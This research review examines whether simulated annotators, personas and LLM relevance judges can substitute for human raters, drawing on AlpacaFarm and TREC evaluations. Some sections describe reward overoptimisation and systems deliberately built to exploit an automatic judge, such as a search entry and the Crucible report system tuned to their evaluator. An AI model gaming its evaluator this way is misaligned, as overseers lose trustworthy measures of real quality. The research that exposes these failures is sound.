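Random label flips, like those in AlpacaFarm, can make the overall amount of disagreement realistic, but they spread it evenly over easy and hard pairs. Simulating contested pairs requires human data on which pairs people disagree about.

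### Can persona prompts simulate different people?

Researchers who study personalisation need raters with different tastes, and there are two main ways to simulate them. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wrote descriptions of 1,586 imaginary Americans, starting from individual records in US census data and adding personality traits, values and quirks. GPT-4 removed inconsistent profiles and filled in details such as lifestyle.

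To make a preference pair, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing a profile, then rewrote the answer to suit one of the personas. Each pair is labeled on the assumption that the persona prefers the rewritten answer. The dataset has 317,200 such pairs. When GPT-4 played the persona, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time. This mostly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself, since it had helped write the profile and had written both answers.

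Castricato and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with 80 human participants, who each imitated one of 20 personas. Agreement was good, with kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. However, the participants were also guessing what someone else would like. If real retired farmers have different tastes from the ones people imagine, GPT-4 and the participants could agree on the same stereotype. The check shows that GPT-4 plays a role much as people would, but testing whether it matches real farmers would require the farmers' own preferences.

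In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built simulated users from reward models rather than from descriptions of people. They collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored every response with ten public reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights that add up to one, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores.

Suppose two reward models give response X scores of 2 and 6, and response Y scores of 4 and 1. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on these models scores X at 3.2 and Y at 3.1, so the user prefers X. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores are 2.8 and 3.4, and the user prefers Y. Zollo and colleagues drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how alike the users are. At low α, each user follows one or two reward models closely, while at high α, all users approach the same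 average.

These users disagreed far more than personas did. One response won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts among 1,000 users, compared with about 90% among 500 persona descriptions. The comparison is a bit unfair to personas, because Zollo and colleagues gave the descriptions to a reward model, which wasn't trained to play roles.

Disagreement between reward models also differs from disagreement between people. Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users' opinions with those in US surveys, using a score that equals one for a perfect match. The simulated users scored between 0.81 and 0.84 for the demographic groups in the main comparison. But Ada, a small early language model, scored between 0.79 and 0.83 for the same groups, so the test is weak evidence that the simulated users are lifelike. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that they are, and instead offer them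 as a challenging environment for developing algorithms, which seems reasonable.

Comparisons with real respondents show the problems with personas more clearly. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic identities and found that the models could misrepresent the groups and make their members seem too similar.

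*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) compared 14,000 simulated respondents with real participants in the European Social Survey. Each simulated respondent had the attributes of one real participant, and both answered the same 15 attitude questions. These attributes explained 19% of the variance in the real people's answers. On the same scale, the figure was 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Personas with different profiles therefore gave answers that differed too much.

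Personas with the same profile gave answers that were too similar. Repeated runs of a persona produced only 12% as much variation as the attributes leave unexplained in people. The simulated answers also varied along fewer dimensions. Suchecki and Florès calculated an effective number of dimensions, which would be 15 if the answers to all the questions varied independently and one if they all moved together. This number was nearly ten for people and about five for each model.

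The simulated answers correlated weakly with those of the matched person, at 0.28 and 0.26, partly because a profile contains limited information. If attributes explain 19% of the variance, even the best possible prediction from them would correlate at only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with an individual's answers.

These were survey attitudes rather than preferences between responses, but the finding probably applies to personalisation research too. A method that infers users' tastes from their demographics would look much more effective on these personas than on people, because the profile determines much more of what a persona answers.

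Giving a model more information about each person makes its simulated answers more accurate, mostly at the group level. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the background and earlier survey answers of Dutch panel members, then tested them on later answers from the same people. On one of the two tasks, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no personal information and 53.1% with a full profile and the most relevant earlier answers. The added information also reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers by over 40%, from 0.530 to 0.306. The personas did worst on questions where people's answers varied a lot and for respondents with unusual answers, which are the cases that matter most in a study of disagreement.

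Training on human answers may help more than a better prompt. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict if an interviewee's attitude was positive, neutral or negative. GPT-4o was right 43% of the time with worked examples in its prompt. Three much smaller models that Lin and colleagues trained on interviews and surveys were right 55–57% of the time. The training data included interviews from the same project, so this advantage might shrink on a new population.

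Personas don't always lose as much of the variation between people as these studies suggest. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) compared simulated and human participants in three psychology experiments. Adding personal information brought the spread of answers substantially closer to the human spread in two experiments and made little difference in the third. It also removed a false positive, an effect that the model showed without personas but the human participants did not. Even with these improvements, personas can still be poor substitutes for individuals.

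Many studies don't specify whom their personas should resemble, so there is no target population to check the personas against. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies from leading AI venues and found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population". Only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

### Are human labels a better standard?

All of these comparisons treat human labels as the standard, and there is a serious case against doing so. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. People also form preferences on the spot, depending on how a question is worded. Raters may also interpret the same instruction differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean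 emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of this in two datasets. One rater in PRISM saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

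These inconsistencies also affect the aggregate labels. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So even a dataset of human labels depends on a decision about whose labels to keep.

This evidence has some weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of 44 inconsistent repeat ratings in PRISM as cases where the rater had no real preference. But they decided this partly by whether the content gave any plausible basis for a preference, so the figure depends heavily on their judgement. Their examples also come from numerical ratings, and they accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

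Still, the objection weakens agreement as evidence. If human labels are noisy, a model can have a low agreement rate without being wrong about what people typically prefer. The rate can also be high partly because the model responds to the wording of the question the same way people do. An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher also knows how often people give the same label when asked again.

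A model's consistent labels are not necessarily a better measure of what people want. If a model scores the reply to "Hello" at 70 every time, the rater may still have no true preference for that score to match. When people's answers depend on the wording, a model that always gives the same answer produces only one of several possible human answers, and its consistency doesn't show that this answer is the right one. The model's errors also remain systematic. Llama's preference for longer answers would be just as much of a bias if the SciArena researchers' labels had been twice as noisy.

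The people who use the finished model will be just as inconsistent as the annotators. A claim that they will prefer the model is a prediction about their choices, so only their choices can confirm it. If the claim is about accuracy or safety, preferences may be the wrong standard, and a benchmark with fixed answers or experts with access to the sources would be better.

Researchers who doubt their human labels can improve them by showing people some of the same pairs again, rewording the instructions, or collecting more labels for contested pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. It would also give simulated annotators a more suitable target, namely how often people choose each response and how stable those choices are.

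## Do method rankings found in simulation hold with human raters?

A simulated annotator can misjudge many individual pairs and still rank methods correctly. AlpacaFarm first tested this and found that methods ranked almost the same in simulation as with human labels and human evaluators. But people did not prefer the best model trained on simulated labels to the model it started from.

The experiment by Dubois and colleagues is now dated. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on simple single-turn prompts, and their human feedback came from 13 crowdworkers. The experiment still matters because they ran the same methods twice, once entirely in simulation and once entirely with people, and nobody appears to have repeated that full comparison with newer language models.

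### One experiment, run twice

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting model, called SFT 10k (for supervised fine-tuning), wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and both simulated annotators and crowdworkers labelled these pairs. Every preference method started from SFT 10k.

The pool of 13 simulated annotators had five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, as Dubois and colleagues describe in their appendix. One GPT-4 prompt asked for long answers and another for short ones. Most of the disagreement within the pool came from differences between the three models rather than between prompts.

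The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels by replacing a random half of all the labels with coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the original label, so only a quarter of the labels change. This method also halves the cost. The same pool, without the flips, scored the finished models.

For the human pipeline, the researchers gave 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. Labelling the training pairs cost $3,000, and evaluating one model cost $242. The researchers later dropped a worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That is chance level, so the worker was probably careless, but dropping them made the human standard depend slightly on agreement with a simulated annotator.

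Four methods that learn from preference pairs went through both pipelines:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model against a reward model.
- **Best-of-1024** trains only the reward model and uses it for best-of-n sampling, with 1,024 responses to each prompt.
- **Expert iteration** fine-tunes the language model on the winners of best-of-n sampling.
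- **Binary FeedME** uses no reward model and simply fine-tunes on the preferred response in each pair.

### How closely did the rankings match?

The table gives each model's win rate against Davinci003, with standard errors of at most 1.8 points. SFT 52k is LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on a larger set of example answers. The last four rows are existing models, so their two columns differ only in the evaluator.

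| Model | Simulated pipeline | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, not fine-tuned | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Dubois and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For n models, with d the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

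1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places between the simulated and human rankings. Each swap adds 2 to the sum of squared rank differences, so the Spearman correlation over ten models is 1 − 24/990, or 0.98. Over the six models that the researchers trained themselves, there is one swap and the correlation is 0.94.

In one swap, people preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k, while the simulator put SFT 52k ahead by 2.5 points. In the other, people put PPO ahead of ChatGPT by 2.2 points, while the simulator put ChatGPT ahead by 14.6. Dubois and colleagues consider neither a major mistake, since nobody would expect much difference between the SFT models or expect a 7B model to be much better than ChatGPT. They had also told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, which probably lost it votes from crowdworkers who liked long answers.

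That seems fair for the SFT models, whose win rates are close enough for chance to explain the swap. The ChatGPT result is harder to dismiss, because the simulator scored ChatGPT and GPT-4 about nine points higher than people did on the same outputs. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour outputs from their own underlying model, which may be part of the reason.

The simulator also wrongly ranked PPO below the reference model, Davinci003, which PPO beat with human raters. Adding Davinci003 as an eleventh model with a win rate of 50% lowers the correlation to 0.95.

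The simulator did predict the size of PPO's improvement well. PPO gained 10.1 points over SFT 10k in simulation and 10.8 points with human labels and human evaluators. A researcher who used AlpacaFarm to decide whether to try PPO would have decided correctly.

### People did not prefer the model trained in simulation

The crowdworkers also rated the PPO model trained on the simulated labels. Its win rate was 43%, compared with 44% for SFT 10k. With 805 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +4 points, which rules out a gain close to the 10 points measured in simulation. In the two-by-two comparison of label sources and evaluators, the inflation was about 11 points.

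PPO trained on human labels reached 55% in the same kind of evaluation. PPO trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, with no flips, reached 50%. So the cheap single-prompt labels produced a model that people liked better than SFT 10k, but the labels designed to resemble human ones did not.

One example shows what the simulated gain could consist of. When asked "Who made Berlin?", SFT 10k answered that the German people did. The model trained on noisy simulated labels wrote a long history in which the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". The model trained on human labels also wrote a long answer with mistakes, such as calling Otto von Bismarck a mayor, but its history was less fanciful.

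Length bias probably doesn't explain the failure by itself. People chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators chose it 64% of the time, and PPO made answers much longer with either set of labels. The average length was 278 characters for SFT 10k and rose to 683 after 40 steps of PPO on human labels. With simulated labels, the average was 637 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80.

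The flipped labels are a more likely cause, given how much better the GPT-4 labels did. But switching to the single GPT-4 prompt also removed two weaker judges, ChatGPT and Davinci003, from the pool, and the experiment doesn't separate the two changes. Dubois and colleagues also used a penalty for moving away from SFT 10k, which was ten times weaker for simulated PPO than for human PPO (0.002 against 0.02). They tuned it separately because the two reward models had different scales, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a setting that works in simulation may not suit human labels, and they list this among AlpacaFarm's limits.

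### Why was the more accurate annotator a worse simulation?

The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human raters on 65% of pairs. The full pool of simulated annotators also agreed on 65% before any of its labels were flipped. Flipping a quarter of them should lower that to about 57.5% (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%). By agreement rate, the single GPT-4 prompt was the better substitute for a human rater.

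Using GPT-4 for both labels and evaluation gave misleading results about the methods. Win rates kept rising as the methods pushed the learned reward higher, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell, the usual sign of overoptimisation, and the noisy pool reproduced this pattern. Best-of-16 had a human win rate of 51% and best-of-1024 had 50.7%, so generating 64 times as many responses did not help. Dubois and colleagues put the contrast a little more cautiously in an October 2023 talk, saying that GPT-4 feedback does not lead to "much" overoptimisation.

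The difference comes from how easily a reward model can learn each set of labels. GPT-4's labels were consistent, so the reward model could closely match its preferences, and responses with very high scores were usually ones GPT-4 preferred. Contradictory labels leave larger errors in the reward model. The harder a method searches for high scores, the more often it finds responses that the reward model has overrated.

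Flips reduce the information in each label. If the pool prefers response A with probability p, flipping 25% of the labels changes that probability to 0.25 + 0.5p, so an 80% preference becomes 65%. The labels still favor the same response, but a researcher needs at least four times as many to estimate p equally well. The 10,000 noisy labels therefore carried at most as much information as 2,500 clean ones.

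Agreement rates are a poor guide here because more consistent annotators score higher on them. Dubois and colleagues also measured variance, defined as how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13, without flips | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, with 25% flips | 0.43 |

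They then used best-of-n sampling to test the noisy pool's label flips and its 13 different annotators separately. The pool without flips showed no overoptimisation, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips did. Realistic overoptimisation in this simulator therefore required label noise, and having different annotators mattered much less.

This success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the amount of noise to produce overoptimisation. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and picked 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused overoptimisation, so the noisy pool was certain to pass this test.

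The chosen flip rate of 25% also made the labels noisier than human ones, with a variance of 0.43 compared with 0.35. A rough calculation suggests that 11% flips would have been enough to match people. It assumes that, before flipping, each label in the pool differs from the typical answer with the same probability on every pair. A probability of 20% reproduces the measured variances of 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with 25% flips. With 17.5% flips, the calculated variance is 0.39, still above the human figure.

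Yet the human labels caused overoptimisation, while the noisier labels with 17.5% random flips did not. The human labels probably contained something other than random noise, such as lasting differences in taste between workers or errors concentrated on certain kinds of response. Random flips imitate the effect of these on PPO and best-of-n, but may not for a method that responds to the pattern of errors. For example, a filter for unreliable raters would find none to remove if every label were equally likely to be flipped.

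Dubois and colleagues describe the result as a tradeoff between faithfulness and performance. Researchers comparing methods need labels that are about as hard to learn from as human ones, but developers trying to build a good model need the cleanest labels available.

### What can a correlation of 0.98 support?

The correlation of 0.98 includes ten models, but the researchers reran only four methods with different labels, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the other six were existing models, which test only the evaluator. The last two were SFT models, which don't learn from preference pairs, so they were also the same in both pipelines.

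Those four methods came out in the same order both times, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.083. *FigMirror* (2026), which compares an automatic score for chart-drawing systems with human choices, reports a correlation of 0.90 over five methods, with the same p-value, and calls it "suggestive, not conclusive". The same description suits AlpacaFarm's result. Three of its four methods also shared a reward model within each pipeline, so they were not very different.

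Small changes could have altered the result. PPO led best-of-1024 by only 1.8 points in simulation, less than the standard error of the difference. SFT 10k led Binary FeedME by 0.1 points, or about one prompt in 805. If those two had swapped places, the correlation over the six trained models would have been 0.83 instead of 0.94. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that a high correlation can arise because human and automatic scores happened to line up in one data collection, and that a repeat might not reproduce it.

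The wide range of quality also made the models easy to rank. Human win rates ran from 6.5% to 69.8%, and any useful evaluator would rank GPT-4 above LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning. Of the 45 pairs of models, 39 differed by at least five points in human win rate. The simulator ordered all 39 correctly, but only four of the six closer pairs. Six pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but close comparisons matter because a new filter might well improve on its baseline by less than five points.

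The same problem occurs in other fields. In machine translation, *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that one extremely poor English–German system was enough to give every automatic metric a correlation above 0.97 with human scores. This was Pearson correlation, which is more sensitive to outliers than Spearman's. However, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that easy-to-rank pairs of systems also raise rank correlations, and recommends computing these correlations on pairs as close as those researchers compare in practice.

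Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, compared language-model judges' rankings of 18 models with human rankings from Chatbot Arena. The best judges had correlations above 0.9 across all the models, but almost every judge did much worse on pairs of similar models. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o's tau fell by 0.25 for models within about 40 Arena points of each other, which means it put another one in eight pairs in the wrong order. A 40-point gap corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of 56%. Human noise is unlikely to explain the drop, because Gao and colleagues excluded pairs whose human ratings had overlapping confidence intervals.

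AlpacaFarm also compared only training algorithms. Every preference method learned from the same 10,000 pairs, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about methods for collecting, selecting or filtering preference data. It did not test whether simulation wrongly rejects good methods either. Two other training methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did badly during development, so AlpacaFarm never ran them with human labels.

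Its evaluation prompts have somewhat better support. Simulated win rates on the 805 instructions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those on 200 real requests from users of a public demo. But the same simulated annotators scored both sets, so this result doesn't support the choice of evaluator.

### Later tests cover parts of the question

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators were much stronger than the 7B model under study. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the most capable models have no such annotator available, so the study could not be repeated on those models under the same conditions.

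In the closest later experiment, which concerns model transfer, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which of nine public reward models would be the best source of labels (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). Each model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a pair. The researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models, without knowing which was which.

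The nine label sources were popular reward models, chosen partly for their high scores on an existing benchmark. The best one raised the model's Arena score from 1178 to 1216, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons with the original. But four produced models that scored slightly below the original, though the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Larger reward models did not always do better. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, finished last, and a 7-billion-parameter model did much better than a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

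Among the measurements Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on individual human-labelled pairs best predicted these results. They also had each reward model rank 20 existing chat models, but the correlation between its ranking and the human ranking had almost no relation to how well the trained models did. Nine label sources are a small sample, but the finding suggests that a correlation like AlpacaFarm's is weak evidence for model transfer.

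Pair accuracy seems to be less useful for choosing an evaluator. Gao and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's human labels to rank judge models by their accuracy on pairs and by how well they ordered whole systems, and the two rankings differed substantially. This is consistent with AlpacaFarm's results for GPT-4, whose accurate labels produced a better model when used for training but a misleading comparison of methods. Researchers should therefore check a simulated annotator on the task it will perform.

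Frick and colleagues varied the label source but not the training method, so their study can't show whether a ranking of methods holds. Some evidence comes from robotics and game-like control tasks, where researchers have run the same algorithms on human labels and on labels computed from the task's reward. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), crowdsourced labels did about as well as computed ones in most environments. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that its new method had the best average score with either kind of label. But one baseline did much worse with computed labels than with human ones, while the new method's results hardly changed. A study that used only computed labels would have found the right best method but exaggerated its lead over that baseline.

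## Can a method succeed only against its own simulator?

A method's success can be at least partly limited to its own simulator. The best-measured case comes from search-engine evaluation, where researchers used a language-model judge to sort each system's results. Human assessments confirmed that the results improved. But when the same judge also scored the systems, its scores were far too high and no longer showed which of the best systems was better.

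### The claim that a model could replace human assessors

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run every year since 1991, compares search systems on shared tasks. Each system returns a ranked list of passages for each query. Human assessors read the top passages from all the systems and grade them for relevance to the query. These grades are called relevance judgements. Soboroff estimates that judging a typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks.

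Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is a common measure of a system's results. It adds up the grades of the returned passages, giving less weight to those lower in the list, and divides by the total for the best possible list, so a perfect ranking scores 1. To compare two evaluators, researchers rank the systems by each evaluator's scores and compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

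Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could do the assessors' job. Their judge, UMBRELA, is an open-source version of the relevance assessor behind Microsoft's Bing. It prompts GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. They used UMBRELA's grades and human assessors' grades to rank 75 runs (each one system's set of results) from a 2024 TREC task. The two rankings had a tau of 0.89, so they disagreed on about 5.5% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgements "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". Having people correct UMBRELA's grades did not bring the ranking any closer to the fully manual one, so they saw no obvious benefit in paying for the corrections.

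UMBRELA gave higher grades than the assessors did. On the 27 queries that people graded without help from a model, the assessors gave the lowest grade to an average of 172 of 332 passages, while UMBRELA gave it to 108. Higher grades need not change the ranking of systems if they raise every system's score equally.

System rankings can agree well even when individual grades don't. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMBRELA's kappa with human assessors was only 0.42 to 0.50 on five earlier TREC collections, yet the system rankings based on UMBRELA's grades and on human grades had a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 on one common measure of search quality. Many grading errors cancel out over dozens of queries if they are unrelated to which system returned the passage, but they are no longer unrelated when one of the systems uses the judge.

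### Were the best systems in the right order?

In a December 2024 reply to Upadhyay and colleagues, last revised in January 2026, Clarke and Dietz pointed out that some of the 75 systems were much worse than the rest, which made them easy to rank and raised tau. Without the bottom 15, tau was about 0.84. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, which means the UMBRELA and human rankings put about a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite order. The system ranked first with UMBRELA would have come fifth with human assessors.

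Few of these systems contained a language-model evaluator, so circularity can't explain much of the disagreement. Instead, UMBRELA, like AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, had trouble with close comparisons. This weakness matters because a new search method usually has to beat the best existing ones, not the average entry.

Two of the entries, both from a team called WaterlooClarke, did use a model's judgements. The team designed one of them to exploit automatic evaluation. It pooled the top 20 results from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. This entry came fifth with UMBRELA but 28th with human assessors. For the other, the team reordered the organisers' baseline results by a model's grades, which raised the baseline from seventh to third with UMBRELA and from ninth to fourth with human assessors. A high score from a model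 judge is therefore not enough to show whether a method has really improved the results.

### What happens when every system uses the judge?

Clarke and Dietz's re-ranking experiment, mentioned earlier, simulated a future in which every search system had adopted UMBRELA. It had four steps:

1. Take the ranked list of passages that each system submitted for each query.
2. Sort the list by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order where grades are tied.
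3. Score the new list with the human grades.
4. Score it again with the same UMBRELA grades that determined its order.

A made-up example shows how the two scores come apart. Suppose a system returns three passages in the order A, B, C.

| Passage | UMBRELA's grade | Human grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

In a standard version of NDCG, the passage in position i contributes its grade divided by log₂(i + 1). If these are the only relevant passages, the original order scores 0.82 on UMBRELA's grades and 0.91 on the human grades. Sorting by UMBRELA's grades gives B, C, A, which scores 1.00 on UMBRELA's grades and 0.94 on the human grades. Moving B to the top is correct and raises both scores. Putting C above A is a mistake, but it also raises the score on UMBRELA's grades.

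The table gives Kendall's tau between the two evaluators in the real experiment. The human scores determined which systems counted as the top ones.

| Systems | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five systems means the evaluators disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 when UMBRELA judged them but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did.

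The re-ranking did help by human standards, so a developer who adopted it because of UMBRELA's scores would have made the right decision but greatly overestimated the benefit. In terms of the earlier error decomposition, sorting by UMBRELA's grades selects for both human value and UMBRELA's errors. The evaluator has exactly the same errors, so its scores overstate the improvement.

The harm comes when someone compares the twelve re-ranked systems with a new one. A new system that doesn't use UMBRELA might score 0.75 with people and 0.85 with UMBRELA. It would be better than all twelve, but UMBRELA would rank it below every one of them.

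The fall in tau is weaker evidence than the inflated scores. Among the top 20 systems, re-ranking lowered tau by only 0.07, which is about seven more pairs in the wrong order out of 190. Most of the disagreement about these systems existed before re-ranking. Re-ranking also makes systems more alike, because it sorts all their results by the same grades. Similar systems are hard to order even for an unbiased evaluator.

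Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that people judged only 27 queries and that the results have no error bars. If the difference between two systems varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average difference over 27 queries is about 0.02, which is half the gap between the highest and lowest human scores among the twelve systems. The exact order at the top and the −0.40 could therefore be largely noise.

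The experiment is also an extreme case because it used the same grades to sort the results and to evaluate them. A developer who ran UMBRELA separately would get slightly different grades, and one who used another model would get grades with fewer of UMBRELA's errors.

### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff argues against model-written relevance judgements because retrieval and evaluation are, in his view, the same problem: predicting which documents are relevant. If researchers believe a model is the best available assessor, they should use it as the search system. If they use its judgements to score other systems instead, no system can score higher than the model. This objection applies even if nobody exploits the judgements.

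NDCG and similar measures are highest when every document marked relevant comes before every document that isn't. A list that departs from this order can't score higher, even if it does so because some documents are marked incorrectly.

This limits scores, but it doesn't always put systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right about 90 of 100 passages, each of which is either relevant or not. A perfect system agrees with the judge on 90. A system that is right about 80 and makes errors independent of the judge's agrees on about 74, so it correctly ranks below the perfect system. But a system that copies the judge agrees on all 100 and scores higher than the perfect system, even though it is wrong about ten. The ceiling distorts rankings most when some systems can imitate the judge, as re-ranking allows. Soboroff expects a similar problem with new models, which could score worse than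 older ones wherever they correct an older judge's mistakes.

Human judgements also limit the performance an evaluation can measure. If a second assessor entered TREC as a search system, they would score below 1 wherever they disagreed with the first. Soboroff accepts this limit because search systems are meant to understand documents and requests as well as people do. He also cites a 1998 study in which Ellen Voorhees found that assessors' disagreements didn't affect the relative order of systems. Those systems presumably had no access to any one assessor's quirks, but a system that includes UMBRELA has all of UMBRELA's quirks built in.

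*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how scores can cluster near the maximum. Its system, Crucible, writes reports with citations. In one TREC 2025 task, having Crucible discard any sentence that failed the evaluator's test of whether the cited document supported it raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the different versions of the system all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task that year, human annotators found clear differences between methods, with scores of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the automatic scores left almost no room to tell good citations from better ones.

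Human-written answer keys don't prevent the problem if a system can predict them. For 19 report requests, TREC assessors had listed, without help from a model, the facts that a good report should contain. When Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible these facts and also let it filter its sentences with the evaluator's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. They then compared one of these filtered reports with an ordinary Crucible report and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one team member found the filtered report's citations more faithful. As with UMBRELA, part of the improvement was probably real, but a single pair of reports is weak evidence of how much.

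### Do significance tests catch the error?

A significance test checks whether a difference could be due to the particular queries used. It can't detect an evaluator's bias, and more queries make a biased difference look more certain. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge gives one of them an average advantage of 0.01, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 between queries. With 50 queries, the false advantage is 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 500, it is 2.2 standard errors, which would usually be considered significant.

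In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) measured how often this kind of error might occur. They used five years of TREC results, with human grades for 43 to 82 queries a year and GPT-4 grades for 146 to 618 others. They tested every pair of systems for a significant difference at the 5% level, once with each set of grades, and treated the human result as correct.

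Most of the differences that were significant with human grades were also significant with GPT-4's grades. But 54% to 94% of the pairs with no significant difference under human grades had one under GPT-4's, depending on the year and the measure. This was partly because there were more GPT-4 queries than human ones. When Otero and colleagues sampled the same number of each, the rate fell to between 36% and 72%.

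These percentages probably overstate the errors. A difference that isn't significant over 43 queries may still be real, so some of the differences found only with GPT-4's grades could be real too. The two sets of grades also covered different queries, and two sets of human grades on different queries would also disagree on some pairs. Without measuring that disagreement, it is hard to say how much of the false-positive rate is due to GPT-4. Still, a researcher who relied on GPT-4's grades would often have reported a significant improvement where the human grades showed none.

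### Why a judge's validation can expire

Clarke and Dietz predict that search developers will build model judgements into their systems to improve them, without intending to cheat. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz develops this into what she calls a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers check a judge against human assessments of existing systems and find that it works. Developers then use similar judges to rank results, filter training data or generate labels. The new systems are better, but they share errors with the judge that the old ones didn't, so the original check no longer applies.

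Meng and colleagues provide some evidence that a conventional check can miss this. They turned eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results, into judges. Each judge tended to give its highest scores to its own re-ranker and others from the same family. For example, the judge based on RankLLaMA-7B put RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while the judge based on RankLLaMA-13B reversed that order, so at least one of them is wrong. Yet when the two judges ranked the systems originally submitted to TREC by the same measure of search quality, both rankings had a tau of about 0.8 to 0.9 with the human ranking. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, also found that model judges favour model-based rankers and have difficulty detecting small differences between systems.

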